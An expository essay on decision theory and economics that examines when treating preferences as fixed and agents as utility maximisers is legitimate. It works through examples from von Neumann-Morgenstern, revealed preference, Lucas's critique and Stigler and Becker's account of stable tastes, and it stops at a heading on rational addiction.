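# Treating preferences as fixed and agents as utility maximisers: when the model holds and when it fails

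## Preferences, utility functions and what "fixed" can mean

The standard model of choice in economics and decision theory describes an agent, usually a person but sometimes a household or a firm, by what it believes its actions will bring about and how it ranks the results. The agent chooses the available action that is best by that ranking, given its beliefs. Economists use the model to predict how people respond to prices, and philosophers use it as an account of what rational choice requires. In both uses, theorists normally take the ranking as given, without asking where it came from or whether the agent would do better to want something else.

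Critics reply that people's wants change, that laws and jobs help to shape them, and that some of the hardest choices people face are about what to want. Much of the disagreement depends on what "fixed" means, because the word covers several different claims. These are hard to distinguish without first understanding what a preference is and what the numbers attached to it represent.

### Rankings and numbers

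The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent ranks one thing against another. Economists use the word more broadly than most people do. In ordinary speech, a woman can prefer an evening out and still stay at home because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that she preferred to stay at home, since the promise is part of what determines her preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023) that a preference in this sense covers everything that bears on a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. It need not be selfish. Parents who choose shoes to suit their child's feet are acting on their own preferences.

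The things an agent ranks also have to be specific. Someone choosing between coffee and beer will want to know what time it is, so agents in the model rank whole situations, such as coffee with breakfast or beer after mowing the lawn.

Suppose an agent ranks a list of options from best to worst, with tied options sharing a rank. If her preferences are complete, every option has a rank. If they are transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, no option needs more than one rank. Any assignment of numbers that gives higher-ranked options higher numbers, and tied options the same number, is a utility function. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 50 and 51, because only their order matters. This is called ordinal utility, and it is enough for most everyday economic theory.

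### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose by when the outcomes are uncertain. For example, a commuter can catch a dependable train or a cheaper bus that sometimes runs late. She would most like to pay the bus fare and arrive on time, next to pay the train fare and arrive on time, and least of all to arrive late. That ranking alone does not determine whether she should risk the bus.

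In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what would settle it. They treated each action as a lottery, with its possible outcomes as prizes, and placed four main conditions on the agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
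- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- Independence: if two lotteries differ in only one prize, her preference between the lotteries follows her preference between those prizes.

Another rule is that only the final odds matter, so a coin toss whose prize is entry to a second coin toss counts as a one-in-four chance of winning. This rule excludes any enjoyment of the gamble itself.

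The theorem is that an agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. There is a function U such that the utility of a lottery giving A with probability p and B otherwise is p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B), and she prefers the lottery with the higher utility.

The commuter shows where such numbers come from. Give her best outcome, on time for the bus fare, a utility of 100, and her worst, late for the bus fare, a utility of 0. Then ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, she would find exactly as good as a certain arrival by train. At the old train fare her answer is 85 per cent, so that outcome gets 85. At the new, higher fare her answer is 70 per cent, so it gets 70. She believes the bus is on time three mornings in four:

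Bus: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75

Train at the old fare: 85

Train at the new fare: 70

Before the rise she should take the train, and after it the bus. Her ranking of outcomes has stayed the same, but her preference between train and bus has reversed. Hausman notices a tension in the usual claim that economists take preferences as given. Economists can say a good deal about why an investor no longer wants a company's shares when a lawsuit turns out badly, but they don't explain the investor's underlying preference for higher returns.

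The numbers are unique only up to scale and zero point. Doubling every utility and adding 5 gives the bus 155 and the dearer train 145, and the advice is the same. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares this with temperature. If Bristol is at 20 degrees Celsius and Irkutsk at 10, Bristol's figure is twice Irkutsk's, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. For the same reason, it makes no sense to say that the commuter values one outcome twice as much as another. Differences can still be compared, because the added constant cancels when one utility is subtracted from another and the multiplier stretches every gap equally. We can therefore say that the step from lateness to the dearer train matters more to her than the step from the dearer train to a punctual bus. The theorem provides no way to compare her 70 with anyone else's.

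All four conditions have their critics. Continuity implies that someone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, would accept some small enough risk of the torture to get $100 instead of $10. Hausman asks whether refusing would be irrational. Completeness is doubtful because people often cannot rank two options. Critics also dispute the usual defence of transitivity, that people who violate it would pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with.

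### What the numbers measure

The theorem establishes that suitable numbers exist but leaves open what they represent. On one reading, which Pettigrew calls constructivist and others call behaviourist, the ranking comes first and the utilities summarise it, so giving the new train fare a 70 just restates the odds the commuter would accept. On the realist or mentalist reading, the utilities measure how much she cares about things like punctuality and money, and these attitudes, together with her beliefs, produce the ranking.

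*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. Observers explain the trip by his wish for coffee and his belief that the café has some. Dietrich and List hold that the wish and the belief are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They accuse behaviourists of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence economists ever had, economics could still be about the wishes and beliefs behind them.

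A more direct difficulty with defining preference by choice is that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so inferring his preferences from his choice alone would imply that he preferred death to elopement. Hausman concludes that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believed.

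The behavioural reading still has defenders. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even theorists who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should adopt it. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing what people do, but that advising them requires the behavioural one.

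One can accept that preferences are states of mind without treating utility as an inner quantity, as Hausman does. For him, utility only marks an option's place in the ranking, and nobody pursues it as a further good alongside health or a faster internet connection. He does allow that utilities derived from lotteries indicate the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but the four conditions are not enough to support this. The commuter's 70 might mean that she hardly minds the new fare, or that she minds it a great deal but hates gambling on being late even more. Her choices among lotteries would be the same in both cases. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, the decision analyst Rakesh Sarin (1982) worked out what must be added before such numbers can count as strengths of preference. The key assumption is roughly that how much better one act is than another if it rains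 does not depend on what both would have yielded had it stayed dry.

The choice of reading matters for anyone whose values may change. An objector might tell Pettigrew that future values pose no special problem, since a person's present utilities already include whatever weight she now wants to give those values. Pettigrew concedes that a constructivist could say this. He is a realist because he wants a theory people can use to deliberate, and when people deliberate, they consider what the world is like and what they value before they form a preference.

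### Four meanings of "fixed"

An economist studying the fare rise who treats commuters' preferences as fixed may mean only that they are given, in the sense that her model starts from them and does not try to explain them. Hausman understands the textbook assumption largely in this way, as separating the questions economists want to answer from other questions about decisions. Someone who stops to think about her preferences is then outside the model's scope, but she is not irrational.

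Or the economist may mean that preferences are stable over the months she is studying. The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions do not require this, because they apply to a ranking at one moment. A commuter can satisfy them all in March and again in June with a different ranking. The economist needs to assume stability if she wants to predict June's choices from March's answers. Preferences are plainly not stable over a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists habit, imitation, parents, hormones and age as influences on what people want.

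A separate claim is that preferences are exogenous, meaning that the fare rise itself does not affect them. If a commuter grows fonder of quiet carriages as she gets older, her preferences are unstable but still exogenous, because the fare did not cause the change. If the rise pushes her onto a bicycle, and after a winter of cycling she likes it for its own sake, the policy has changed the ranking the economist was using to predict its effects. A preference can also stay stable for decades because of the thing being studied, as when cheap parking sustains a town's taste for driving.

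Lastly, "fixed" can mean beyond rational criticism. This view derives from David Hume. On the usual version, we can rationally criticise a preference only if it conflicts with the agent's other preferences or rests on a false belief.

People easily but mistakenly infer from the other claims that preferences are immune to criticism. Expected utility theory also takes probabilities as given, without explaining where they come from or what justifies them, yet nobody infers that the commuter's beliefs about the bus are immune to criticism. Stable preferences can be criticised too. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He could stay that way all his life and keep his preferences perfectly consistent, but if there is something wrong with his attitude, as most people feel there is, its constancy does not put it right.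 The same is true of exogenous preferences. A passenger who refuses out of superstition to sit in carriage thirteen will refuse at any fare, so the preference is unaffected by price but still open to criticism.

Ultimate preferences may still be beyond criticism, but that claim needs its own argument. The examples used against it often prove less than they seem to. Hausman describes a woman who prefers strawberry ice cream until she reads that it has caused an outbreak of E. coli, and he takes her case to show that even tastes are open to reason. A follower of Hume can accept the whole story and say that the news changed her beliefs about what the ice cream would do to her, a description Hausman himself allows. The example of the superstitious passenger has the same limitation, since the superstition presumably rests on a false belief about the number thirteen. Parfit's man is a harder case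 for the Humean, because he need not be mistaken about any fact.

### The commuter's two questions

When the fare goes up, the commuter asks how she should now get to work. Her question is instrumental because her ends are settled (arrive on time, keep the cost down) and she wants the best way to serve them. The arithmetic above gives the answer. Expected utility theory is meant for questions of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

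A few weeks later, she asks whether she should care less about work. She could try the same method, with "care less" as an option. If she chose it, she would probably be late more often and not mind much. That outcome is poor by her present utilities, which rank lateness lowest, but it may be perfectly good by the utilities she would have afterwards. The formula works with either set and doesn't specify which to use. In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson accordingly describe the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

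Some questions that seem to be about ends are about means. If someone wants to care less about work because worrying keeps her awake, her attitude to work is a means to sleep, and the utility calculation still applies. Her question is about ends only when nothing else she already wants can settle it.

A second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have, can conflict with a person's present tastes. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and regards joking as a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending time with her would change him. An afternoon of Gail's jokes would be a waste by his present tastes, but it would also be progress towards becoming more like her. The formula needs a single number for that afternoon, and his second-order preference doesn't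 settle what it should be. A constructivist can infer the number from Giang's choice once he has made it, but this gives Giang little help while he is deciding.

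## The case for taking preferences as given

Most economists would be content to let Giang decide what to want. They accept that people wonder about this, but they think economists can work out a great deal about prices, taxes and wages without knowing the answer, and have no special skill at finding it.

### Robbins on ends and means

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. His example is Robinson Crusoe with a limited stock of wood. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire, he only needs to know how to make one. If he also wants a fence, he has to decide how to divide the wood, which depends on how much he values each. The economist takes Crusoe's valuations as given and studies what follows from them.

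The valuations can be of any kind. Robbins imagines a community of pleasure-seekers who hear a fiery preacher and become ascetics. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries rises, because people now want churches more than wine. The same theory explains both the old rents and the new ones. Robbins thought economic theory depended no more on fashions in psychology than the multiplication table does. He leaves the question of why people value what they do to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists.

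In his example of the ascetics, Robbins assumes only that someone can tell the economist what people's preferences are. This is less than critics often suppose, since preferences change completely in the example and so need not be stable. But the change comes from a preacher, who has nothing to do with the wine trade. The example gives no guidance on a case where cheap wine itself had made these people pleasure-seekers. An economist predicting the effects of a wine tax would need to know if it had.

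Robbins also had a practical reason for keeping ends out of economics, which is that people who disagree about ends can still agree about the effects of a policy. He imagines a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would never agree on whether it is moral to charge interest, but all of them, or all but Lenin, might agree on what happens when a government regulates the rate. Many political quarrels mix the two kinds of question, and economists can help with the second. They can tell voters what a tariff on food will cost them as consumers, or tell a government that it can't have both stable prices and a stable exchange rate when conditions abroad are changing at a different pace. In his view, voters who still want the tariff once they know its cost are not irrational.

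This is a strong case for separating two subjects, but Robbins goes further when he writes that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine". Even if economists have no way to settle such disagreements, other people may still be able to offer reasons about them. Robbins himself affirms an end at the close of his essay, where he grants that economics matters only to people who think it desirable to choose with knowledge.

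### Friedman on wants and predictions

Milton Friedman gave a more modest reason for taking wants as fixed. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) quotes him as writing, "The economist has little to say about the formation of wants". He calls this a division of labour, in which psychologists study where wants come from and economists trace their consequences. The argument depends on the state of the two disciplines, since economists could borrow a good theory of how wants form if psychologists had one.

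In 1973 Robert Michael and Gary Becker argued that no social science had a theory of how tastes form. Without one, they said, an economist who lets tastes change can explain anything. If sales of a drink fall, for example, the economist can say that people now like it less. Jacobs points out that assuming stable tastes can be just as empty. Suppose someone buys ice cream in July and winter boots in January, with the same income and at the same prices. We can say that her tastes changed, or that she has always preferred ice cream in hot weather and boots in cold. With enough detail of this sort, a stable ranking will fit any series of purchases. George Stigler and Becker later made a research programme of looking for such details, so that economists would never need to explain behaviour by a change in tastes. Either approach is informative only when the economist says beforehand what will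 change behaviour and by how much.

Friedman is better known for his defence of unrealistic assumptions. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he solves equations about angles and momentum, although he doesn't. Friedman argued in 1953 that firms may similarly behave as if they were calculating the most profitable output, even though no manager does the mathematics. Economists have extended this defence to consumers and their utility functions.

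The defence covers only some false assumptions. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, even though both fall through the same air. Friedman concluded that we should ask where a formula works and treat the answer as part of the hypothesis. For preferences, this means asking which predictions are accurate enough when we treat tastes as fixed. That is a reasonable question, but a good record of prediction may not be enough to justify the assumption.

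### Lucas on what has to stay constant

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that models with an excellent forecasting record could be useless for choosing policies. Economists at the time estimated large systems of equations from past data on incomes, spending and prices. To compare two policies, they changed the policy inputs and kept the estimated equations the same. Lucas objected that these equations summarise people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect. When policy changes, expectations change, and so do the equations.

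One of his examples concerns household spending. Suppose, to give it some illustrative numbers, that households spend 90 per cent of their "permanent income", the steady yearly sum that is worth as much to them as the income they expect. They count a pound next year as worth 95p now. They can't tell which changes in their pay will last, so they estimate future pay from past pay, giving each year half the weight of the year after it. Their spending is then:

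Spending = 0.9 × [0.05 × this year's income + 0.95 × (0.5 × this year's income + 0.25 × last year's + 0.125 × the year before's + …)]

An extra £100 this year raises spending by 0.9 × (£5 + £47.50), or £47.25. A statistician could estimate this equation from past data and forecast well with it for years.

Now suppose the government promises every household an extra £100 a year for good, and the households believe it. Permanent income rises by £100, so spending rises at once by £90. If the government instead pays £100 once, and everyone knows it will not be repeated, permanent income rises by only £5 and spending by £4.50. The old equation predicts a rise of £47.25 in both cases, which is about half the right answer in the first and about ten times the right answer in the second.

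The equation fails because its halving weights came from how pay used to vary, and they don't apply to a payment whose future everyone knows. The 90 per cent and the 95p haven't changed, so a forecaster who knew them and what households expected would predict the effects of both policies correctly. One response to Lucas was therefore to estimate the tastes and technology that underlie supply and demand. Blinder (1983), in *A Skeptical Note on the New Econometrics*, describes this programme and, as his title suggests, doubts it.

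Lucas shows that anyone evaluating a new policy needs something that the policy doesn't change, but he doesn't show that preferences meet that requirement. If years of guaranteed payments made households less patient, the 95p would change too, and a model built on it would fail for the same reason as the old equation.

### Mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give an uncompromising defence of the standard model in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, a reply to economists who wanted to use brain scans and psychological experiments. They argue that economic models describe choices, not the brain. Suppose a scanner shows more activity in the reward centres of our commuter's brain when she thinks about the bus than when she thinks about the train, yet she takes the train every morning. An economist who assigns the train a higher utility is only describing her choices, so the scan doesn't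 contradict him.

A second argument is that economists need only data on choices to judge between rival models. If two models predict different choices, economists can observe which choices people make, and if the predictions are the same, economists have no reason to care which model is right. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists can get ideas from psychology, but they object to treating psychological findings as evidence for or against an economic model.

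A 2006 commentary on the economics website Econlib accepted that findings in one field can't refute another field with a different subject. But it criticised Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to making economics and psychology separate by definition.

Lucas's problem also shows a gap in the argument about rival models. Two models can make the same predictions for every choice observed so far and different predictions for choices under an untried policy. Suppose one commuter takes the train from habit and another because she likes it. They behave identically until the line closes for a month, and then the first may never come back. A transport planner would like to know which kind of passenger he has before he closes the line, but he can't yet observe the choices that would tell him. Asking passengers or consulting a psychologist who studies habit may be the best he can do. Gul and Pesendorfer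 can fairly reply that choices will eventually settle the matter, but the planner has to decide before then.

### What choices can reveal

If economists use choices as evidence of preferences, they need a way to check whether those choices fit the model. Paul Samuelson proposed one in 1938, hoping to rid economics of the concept of utility. His rule, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she should not later buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

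Suppose that in January coffee costs £1 a packet and tea costs £2, and a shopper buys one packet of coffee and two of tea. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys two packets of coffee and one of tea.

| | Cost of 1 coffee and 2 teas | Cost of 2 coffees and 1 tea |
|---|---|---|
| January prices | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| February prices | £4 | £5 (bought) |

In January the shopper could have bought February's bundle of two coffees and one tea, and spent the remaining £1 on a third coffee. If she always prefers more of a good to less, three coffees and one tea would have been better than February's bundle. She chose January's bundle instead, so it must be at least as good as three coffees and one tea, and therefore better than February's bundle. The same reasoning applied to her February choice shows that February's bundle is better than January's. No single utility function can rank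 each bundle above the other. The argument needs the assumption that she prefers more of a good, because a shopper who was indifferent to everything could buy anything without contradicting herself.

With more than two purchases, the contradiction can run through a chain, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test any finite list of purchases. Give each purchase i a utility number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which represents how much an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time. A utility function that always values more of a good fits the whole list exactly when we can choose these numbers so that, for every pair of purchases i and j:

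uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i)

For our shopper, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding the inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

When the test succeeds, Afriat's method also produces a utility function. Suppose she had bought three coffees and one tea in January, and one coffee and three teas in February. Each bundle would have cost £7 in the month when she didn't buy it, so neither purchase shows that she rejected the other. We can set both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1, and the following function fits:

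U = the smaller of (coffee + 2 × tea − 5) and (2 × coffee + tea − 5)

Nobody need suppose that she has this formula in her head. Many other functions would fit as well.

The four quantities and four prices fit three explanations of the original shopper's apparent inconsistency. Her tastes may have changed. If she wanted to spend a fifth of her money on coffee in January and four-fifths in February, a perfect maximiser would have bought exactly what she did. Her tastes may instead have stayed the same while she shopped carelessly. She may also take a high price as a sign of quality, in which case "a packet of tea" was not the same option to her in both months. Jacobs observes that testing for either consistent choice or stable preferences requires assuming the other.

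A pass can be equally hard to interpret. Suppose prices stay the same and a consumer's budget rises from £5 to £10. If she spends all her money, whatever she buys with £10 was out of reach when she had £5, so no pair of purchases could break the rule. Jacobs finds this problem in studies of consumption over time, which have rarely found violations. Incomes in the data mostly rose, so consumers had few chances to contradict themselves. Laboratory experiments can avoid this by offering budgets that cross, and they can finish before anyone's tastes have much time to change. Reinhard Sippel's 1997 experiments found substantial rates of violation.

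Even budgets that cross may test very little. Suppose a shopper spends £5 each month on a random mixture of coffee and tea, with every point on her budget line equally likely. She breaks the rule only if she could have afforded January's bundle in February and February's bundle in January. If prices change so that a third of each month's budget line is affordable in the other month, she breaks the rule one time in nine. The other eight times, a utility function fits her choices even though she made them at random.

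### Becker's random shoppers

In a 1962 article, Gary Becker asked how much of the theory of demand would survive if consumers were irrational. As Peck (2004) explains, Becker considered consumers who try to keep buying what they bought before, and others who choose at random. In both cases the market as a whole buys less of a good when its price rises.

Peck (2006) sets out the random case for two goods, in which each consumer spends a random fraction of her income on the first good and the rest on the second. If the average fraction is a half and everyone has £100, average spending on the first good is £50, so consumers buy ten units on average at £5 each and five at £10. Purchases fall even though no consumer has compared the options, because the higher price removes some of the bundles they could have picked.

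On average, these consumers would buy less of the first good even if they were compensated for its higher price. Suppose the second good also costs £5, so that the average consumer starts with ten of each. When the price of the first good doubles, everyone receives another £50, which is just enough to buy the old average bundle. Average spending on the first good rises to £75, which buys only seven and a half at £10 each. Consumers who stick to old habits also buy less on average, because some of them can no longer afford what they used to buy.

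Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, since Becker's consumers still take market prices as given (recounted in Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). This is a fair objection to the claim that Becker explained a whole market without purposeful behaviour, because somebody has to set the prices. It doesn't affect the narrower result about how purchases respond once the price has risen.

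That narrower result means an economist can predict that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce average purchases with little need to worry about whether tastes are fixed or whether anyone is maximising. It also means he can't cite the prediction's success as evidence for utility functions. This is awkward for Friedman's defence, because consumers behave "as if" they were maximising utility and also "as if" they were drawing lots. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense*, judge that defence weak in several respects. They also found six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the alternative hypothesis, which is a more demanding test than checking whether demand slopes downwards.

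Random choice is a poor substitute for preferences when the size of the effect matters. In the two-good example, doubling a good's price while incomes stay the same halves average purchases of it, whether the good is salt or cinema tickets. A finance ministry estimating the revenue from a tax needs to know how differently purchases of the two respond to price, so it has to learn something about what people want.

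### Can we describe choices without beliefs?

Hausman's Romeo example shows why it is hard to learn what people want from what they choose. Romeo's choice of poison misleads anyone who doesn't know that he thought Juliet was dead. Hausman adds that game theory needs preferences over outcomes that a player can't choose between. A chess player's first move, for example, depends on how she ranks the positions her opponent might bring about, and she never chooses directly among those. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics contains claims that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, so economists already rely on other evidence.

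Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of this. It argues that economists have to mention beliefs when they describe the options, but that preference itself can still be a pattern in choices. On this view Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, not death over eloping with her, because those were the options as he saw them. His preference is just his tendency to choose death when he sees the options that way.

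This answers Hausman's charge of incoherence, but it weakens the original attraction of revealed preference, which was that economists could observe choices without speculating about minds. Part of that attraction is lost if they have to know what Romeo believed before they can say what he chose. When Lucas's households receive £100, for example, their spending rises by £90 if they expect more to follow and by £4.50 if they don't. Thoma can describe the two cases as different options, but an economist with only the bank records couldn't tell which option the households had.

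Thoma thinks the behavioural reading is still worthwhile because it keeps economics separate from psychology, suits people who distrust particular psychological theories, and applies to agents who decide in very different ways. The philosopher Lukas Beck replies that treating preferences as mental states has the same advantages, provided the states are defined by what they do. A preference would then be whatever combines with beliefs to produce certain choices, regardless of how the brain does this. Dietrich and List favour this kind of mentalism.

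Thoma argues against that too, with the example of someone who drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday to stay calm before an important meeting. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, an economist has to say that she prefers coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. She may never have thought this; she likes coffee, and on Tuesday she remembered the meeting. Thoma concludes that the ranking describes her choices and not her state of mind. Beck disagrees, because a mental state defined by what it does need not be a conscious thought.

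Critics also say that a pattern in choices can't explain a choice. If "she prefers the train" just means that she chooses the train, it doesn't explain why she took it this morning. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that some explanations work by bringing many facts under one pattern rather than by identifying causes. We learn something when we see that her train ticket, her early alarm and the taxi she took during the strike all fit a single ranking that puts punctuality first. We would learn more from a cause, and anyone who wants to change her behaviour will probably want to know that too.

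Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, attributes to Gul and Pesendorfer almost all of a package of seven doctrines, including the claim that only data on choices bear on economic models. He rejects most of the package but defends the doctrine that statements about preferences in economic models are shorthand for statements about what people would choose. An economist can use a model that mentions preferences while believing only that people's choices follow a certain pattern, just as a physicist can use a model of a frictionless slope while believing only that the friction is small. This reading doesn't limit what counts as evidence, and psychological findings may well help predict the pattern.

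Clarke sets aside Hausman's argument about beliefs. The critics are right on the main point of that argument, since even Thoma uses beliefs to describe options. The remaining dispute is over what "preference" should mean once beliefs are accounted for. An economist forecasting demand can do the same calculations with either meaning.

### When the assumption is legitimate

These arguments support taking preferences as given under four conditions.

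- The change under study does not itself alter the preferences. Lucas's forecaster has to carry something over from the old policy to the new one. If the policy changes people's tastes, a utility function estimated beforehand is no safer than the equations he criticised.
- The period is short compared with the pace at which tastes change. Otherwise an economist who fits one ranking to all the data will mistake a change of taste for an error, or the reverse, as with the shopper's coffee and tea. A month may be short for breakfast drinks and long for a teenager's taste in music.
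- The model describes the options as the agent sees them. An economist who gets Romeo's beliefs wrong will get his preferences wrong, and one who doesn't know whether households expect another payment can't predict what they will do with the first.
- The aim is to predict behaviour or to advise people on how to reach ends they already have. Robbins's economist can say what a tariff will cost. He can't say, as an economist, whether it is worth the cost, and whether people are better off for getting what they prefer is a further question.

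How much the model's failures matter depends on what it is used to predict. Suppose someone spends £20 a month on coffee at £1 a packet, and still spends £20 when a tax raises the price to £2. Her purchases fall from twenty packets to ten, as a model with fixed tastes would predict. But if a year of drinking less coffee weakens her taste for it, and she then spends only £10 a month, she buys five. The model correctly predicts the direction of the change and her purchases in the first few months, but its prediction for the following year is twice what she buys. A shopkeeper could safely use it to order next month's stock, but a health ministry could not safely use it to plan for the next decade.

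The commuter's question about the new fare meets all four conditions if she knows roughly how often the bus is late. Her question about whether to care less about work fails the first condition, because she is considering a change to her own ranking. It also fails the last if nothing else she wants can settle the question.

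## The case that tastes stay the same while prices, skills and information change

A policy could easily meet the requirement to leave preferences alone if tastes never really changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should assume that tastes don't change. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to what each side likes. Stigler and Becker instead proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone.

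Stigler and Becker admitted that they could not prove directly that tastes stay constant. They assumed it because appeals to changed tastes end an inquiry too soon, and the question is then left to psychologists or dropped. An economist who has to assume constant tastes must keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker thought that changes of taste had mostly been "a convenient crutch" for economists who were stuck. Their position is bolder than Friedman's, since he was content to leave the formation of wants to other disciplines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result.

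### Prices that no shop charges

Behaviour often changes when shop prices and incomes haven't, so Stigler and Becker needed a wider idea of price. They took it from a theory that Becker had developed with Robert Michael. In this theory, a household combines the goods it buys with time and skill to produce what its members want, such as meals, health or prestige. Becker and Michael call these products commodities, and the household gets utility from them rather than directly from the goods. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce one more unit.

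Suppose a meal takes £4 of ingredients and an hour of cooking, and the cook could earn £20 in that hour. The meal's shadow price is £24. With practice she needs only half an hour, and the price falls to £14. If a promotion then raises the value of her time to £40 an hour, the price returns to £24. She may cook more and then less, although the supermarket's prices and her liking for home cooking have not changed.

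### Music and heroin

Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds skill. Suppose a beginner's time is worth £20 an hour, and an hour of listening produces one unit of "music appreciation". After a year of concerts, an hour produces two units, so the shadow price of a unit has halved to £10, and she consumes more because of the lower price, with the same tastes as before.

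The beginner's true price is below £20 because each hour also makes her later listening more productive. If an hour now saves her £4 worth of time in future, its true price is £16. This saving shrinks as people age and have fewer years left to use the skill, so the young have more reason to spend time listening.

Whether she spends more hours on music as she improves depends on how elastic her demand is. Demand is elastic if the quantity consumed changes more than proportionally when the price changes, and inelastic if it changes less than proportionally. Heroin reverses the process, since each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. The table gives illustrative figures for both, ignoring the effects on future skill. An hour of music and a dose of heroin each cost £20.

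| | Price of one unit | Units consumed | Hours or doses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| New listener | £20 | 10 | 10 |
| Experienced listener, elastic demand | £10 | 30 | 15 |
| Experienced listener, inelastic demand | £10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| New heroin user | £20 | 10 | 10 |
| Experienced user, elastic demand | £40 | 4 | 8 |
| Experienced user, inelastic demand | £40 | 8 | 16 |

A user whose demand for euphoria is insensitive to price takes more heroin than she used to, but gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker said that this insensitivity causes heroin use to grow, reversing the common view that addiction makes demand insensitive to price. They concluded that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or jailing its dealers, mostly takes money from addicts without much reducing their use.

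They also proposed a test for goods that people use more of as they gain experience. Elastic demand suggests that experience is building skill, and inelastic demand suggests that it is destroying the capacity to enjoy the good. But this inference assumes that the model is right, so testing the model requires separate evidence of what experience does. Such evidence exists for heroin, because doctors can observe that a regular user responds less to a given dose. If regular users of some other drug also responded less to each dose, but had elastic demand and still took more and more of it, the model would be wrong about that drug.

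### Habit, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker treated habit as a way of saving effort. Someone who buys the same thing every week can look for the best price each time, or look once and keep going back to the same shop while its price slowly drifts up. They showed that the cheapest number of purchases between searches is roughly:

√(2 × cost of a search ÷ (price × rate at which the price drifts up per purchase))

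If a search costs £5 of her time, the item costs £10 and the price drifts up by 1 per cent a week, she should look around every ten weeks. If a comparison website cuts the cost of a search to £1.25, she should look every five weeks. An observer might think her more habitual in the first case, but her tastes are the same in both. Similar reasoning explains why the old change their ways less than the young when a country modernises. They have more invested in the old ways and fewer years to profit from learning new ones.

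Advertising is harder to explain with fixed tastes. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its main function is to create wants. Stigler and Becker answered that it changes what people believe they get from a product. Suppose a woman thinks a £100 necklace will bring her two units of prestige, at £50 each. After an advertising campaign she thinks it will bring four, at £25 each, so she buys more jewellery although she values prestige no more than before. Stigler and Becker allowed that such beliefs may be false. On their account, it is hard to say what would count as advertising that changed her tastes. Even if a campaign made her care about prestige for the first time, an economist could say it had only persuaded her that prestige leads to something she already wanted, such as friends.

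They explained fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which is scarce. When other people buy this year's coat, my old one distinguishes me less, and I have to buy the new coat to regain the distinction I had. This explains why people follow fashions in clothes, which others see, and not in car pistons. It also implies that when everyone's income rises, each person spends more on fashion than if only their own income had risen, because everyone else is spending more too. That prediction could be false, which makes this a better explanation than saying that tastes in coats are fickle.

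### Rational addiction and its tests

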